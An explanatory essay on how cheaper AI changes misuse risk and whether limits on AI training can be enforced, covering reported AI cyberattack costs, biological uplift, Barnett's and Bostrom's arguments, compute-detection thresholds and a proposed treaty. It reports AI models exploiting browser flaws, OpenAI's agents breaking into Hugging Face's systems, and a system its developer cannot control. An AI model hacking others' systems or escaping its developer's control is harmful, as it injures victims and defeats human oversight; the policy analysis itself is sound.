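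A short cyberattack can be very cheap to attempt. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. At the developers' list prices, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 before it stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The simulated network had no staff or security software defending it, so a real company would be harder to attack successfully.

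Older capabilities need even less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, at first only people who can rent or buy a data-centre machine can privately run a model with a new capability, but within about a year anyone with a good gaming computer can. The smaller models may be weaker on tasks the tests don't cover.

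### Barriers that cheap computing does not remove

Training a large model takes engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and falling chip prices don't make those engineers easier to find. Downloading a model removes most of this barrier, since the developer has already done the training. An attacker still needs the skill to carry out the attack, but AI can supply some of that too. The easiest of AISI's hacking tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

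Written instructions are less useful for laboratory work because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could carry them out.

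A biological weapon requires equipment and materials as well as knowledge. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even if the knowledge were freely available. These measures would do nothing against a purely digital attack, which needs only a computer and a connection to the target.

Each barrier leaves only a fraction of actors capable, and these fractions multiply. Suppose that of the 100 million people assumed to be able to spend $1,000, one in 1,000 has the skill for a biological attack and one in 100 of those can get the materials. Only 1,000 people remain, and the formula gives a yearly chance of disaster of 1% instead of near certainty. But if help from a model raises the share with the skill to one in ten, 100,000 people remain and the chance rises to 63%. These fractions are invented and the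 real ones are unknown, but the calculation shows that a model that makes people more skilled can increase the danger even if it costs no less to train or run.

Neither barrier would do much to contain a system that its own developer cannot control. The developer would already have the skill to build it, and the system might need no materials beyond the computers it runs on.

Defences against hacking get cheaper along with attacks. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in the Firefox browser and then try to exploit them. Several hundred attempts at exploitation cost about $4,000 and produced only two working attacks, both against a version of the browser without some of its normal protections. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, which favours defenders who search first.

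Defenders still have to get the fix to users before attackers exploit the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet released them in an update, so an attacker could study a fix to find the flaw. Cheaper AI makes this delay more dangerous unless developers also ship updates faster.

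Open-weight models can help the defence directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week. Delangue and Papadatos could each be right about different targets. A large software company can repair its own products quickly, but a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff may stay vulnerable for years after a fix exists.

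## How far can costs fall before limits on AI become unenforceable?

Governments could probably enforce a limit on AI training if a dangerous system took well over 10^26 FLOP to train, because the facility would usually be large enough to find. At 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need only about 80 H100s running for a year, and nobody has shown how inspectors could reliably find so few. Whether the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls that far during a ban depends on the minimum such a system requires and on whether research continues.

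### The argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that governments could probably not keep up a ban on advanced AI for more than a few decades without a global police state. By advanced AI he means a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. His argument has five premises:

1. Training such a system should eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, a figure based on Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. In 2023 that much compute cost about $1 million.
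2. Once someone has trained the system, others can copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices.
3. Computing keeps getting cheaper. Its price has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.
4. Better methods reduce the compute needed even faster, and small groups can find them. Stopping this would take worldwide monitoring and police who suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech.
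5. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the reward for breaking ranks is far smaller.

Barnett admits that the conclusion is uncertain, and it applies only to bans without an end date. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thinks the arguments for expecting a catastrophe are too abstract. He is more sympathetic to licences and compulsory liability insurance.

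A critic commenting on the essay argued that people would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This shows that many states might tolerate harsh surveillance, but not that they would agree on a single worldwide system. If the critic is right, a ban that required a police state would be more likely to collapse than to create one.

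### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett takes his picture of a police state from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could neither keep the method secret for long nor remove the materials, and a few people would use the bomb. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes at least some of these conditions:

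- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

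In his account, the danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions. A high training cost therefore offers little protection if a single successful group could cause a global disaster.

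Bostrom's most general remedy for threats from individuals is surveillance. In his example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an official to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative.

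Cheap AI would resemble the easy bomb if a small group could train a system to cause deliberate harm. Bostrom deals separately with cases where powerful actors have incentives to risk disaster, because preventing these disasters requires cooperation between states. A state racing to build AI might be one such case. Watching citizens more closely would do little if their own government was building the system.

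In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He has seen no data series showing this trend for threats such as guns, germs or hacking. He also warns that laws made for extreme cases tend to be bad laws. The falling cost of attempting a cyberattack with AI doesn't show whether he is right about the trend, because it doesn't measure how much damage attacks do.

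### Which premises need a low floor?

Barnett's first premise holds only if the minimum compute needed to train human-level AI is low and research continues during the ban. Nobody yet knows how to train such a system with 10^24 FLOP, so someone would have to discover the method. If the minimum were 10^28 FLOP, no discovery would let a small group train one on today's chips.

Cheaper chips matter less to the argument than they seem to. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, the compute already costs only about $2 million at $2 per 10^18 FLOP, so chips don't need to improve. If the minimum is 10^28 FLOP, the compute costs about $20 billion, and chips would have to become 10,000 times cheaper to bring that down to $2 million. That would take more than 20 years even if performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year.

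The ban could be broken even if training stayed expensive and research stopped. One country could carry out a very expensive training run, and everyone else could copy the result if it leaked. But only a few countries could afford such a run, so the others could concentrate on watching those few. Ordinary researchers would need policing only if their discoveries could reduce the resources needed for training below what inspectors can detect.

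### Where enforcement fails first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks. Governments must stop monitored chips from doing banned work, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing undeclared chips. For each task, the paper looks for an enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing below which a policy stops working.

There is no clear point at which monitoring known chips stops working, since inspectors know where the chips are and can cut the power. New chips are also relatively easy to track because few companies make them. Both tasks get more expensive as the limit falls and more actors become able to break it.

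As costs fall, inspectors first lose the ability to find undeclared chips. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and is usually recognisable from outside. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, leave fewer records and are far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. If the owner deliberately hides a facility, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

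The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, so legal or political obstacles could stop inspectors sooner. They also cover only specialised AI chips. If consumer graphics cards were enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors would have far more hardware to look for.

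Undeclared chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement. The hidden stock grows every year that governments wait, but if they track every new chip from the factory, it can't grow any further and should shrink as chips wear out. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for, still enough to fill 100 facilities with 10,000 chips each.

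### How much training fits below the breaking point?

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that number gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in a year.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a year | Compared with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 1/125 as many |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1/12 as many |
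| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | The same |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 8 times as many |

If training a dangerous system will always take at least 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer who wants to train one quickly would need a facility large enough that inspectors could probably find it. If the minimum is near 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find a group of chips less than a hundredth of that size.

The boundary is less sharp than it appears in the table, because a developer who trains for longer needs fewer chips. Two thousand H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in five years. A floor would have to be several times higher to rule out slow training runs as well.

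Better chips would also make a ban harder to enforce, since inspectors look for large buildings and heavy power use rather than FLOP. The more pessimistic estimate of the limit for conventional chips is eight times the energy efficiency of the H100, which would let a 10-megawatt site perform about 10^27 FLOP a year. The more optimistic one is 207 times, which would allow about 2.6 × 10^28. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce if chips stopped improving early.

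Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would cap training compute, two at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Of these limits, only 10^27 FLOP would require more chips than the breaking point in a one-year run, so the two stricter proposals depend much more on tracking chips before anyone can hide them.

### Can governments slow the fall?

In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, calculates how long a pause could last if research continued elsewhere. He uses an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in just over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

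Progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have less compute for experiments. Automated research could speed progress up. The next table shows how much the rate of progress matters for a system that at first takes 10^28 FLOP to train, assuming that chips don't improve.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 80 H100s are enough |
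|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 times | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 times | 10.8 | 22.7 |

Restrictions that slowed the fall from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would therefore give inspectors almost seven more years before the requirement fell so low that limits became unenforceable. Nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow the fall, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work.

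In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that restricts research as well as compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because AI would otherwise keep improving on a fixed amount of compute. Progress could also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

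Scher and colleagues expect a ban on AI research to be enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Barnett thinks small experiments and freely shared ideas drive most progress, which would make a ban far more intrusive.

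The largest known gains from better algorithms appear mainly in large training runs, so limits on compute should make similar discoveries harder. But small groups can find useful improvements too, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows, so a research ban that missed these groups would slow progress without stopping it.

Even a partial slowdown could be useful. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. His example is research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material cheaper while only slightly lowering the price of nuclear energy. The trade-off is harder in AI, because the same improvement in training can make both a medical system and a dangerous one cheaper.

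### Lowering the limits in steps

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's members could lower all these limits later.

Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on chips supports the main ban well. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so an owner could carry out training that required approval without having enough chips to attract an inspection.

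Lowering the limits works only for a short time if research continues at its usual pace. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. A very strict initial limit gives some margin, but that margin will last only if research slows.

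Because the supply of chips is concentrated, governments could also close the chip factories and dismantle existing chips. A country that later left the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, but this means a shorter warning if a country decides to break the rules.

A treaty on training also comes too late for models that anyone can already download, several of which were trained with more compute than the proposed maximum. If one of them could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive. They therefore want the treaty in place before anyone trains such a model.

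### What would the extra time cost?

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI systems, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and end the American lead. It would also create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse, such as a register of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the world would live with these drawbacks long before seeing any benefit.

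Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power and about democracies losing ground to authoritarian rivals. His view of surveillance is close to Barnett's: he thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be much more frightening than monitoring chips. But he expects that a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years by relying mainly on chip controls and tightening its limits over time. He doubts that a pause could last for decades. Barnett's argument is about pauses of that length, so both could be right.

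A temporary pause could still be valuable if people used the time to make AI controllable or to build defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences alone would be enough. They expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be too difficult to defend against. They also point out that attackers may have the advantage at first, even where defenders would eventually win.

Pausing AI development also has risks, because people keep dying of causes that advanced AI might cure, and other catastrophes remain possible. Carlsmith puts these at about a 0.75% yearly chance of death for an average person and a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing control of AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage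 point. He thinks the first few years of a pause could easily achieve that, but is less sure about later decades.
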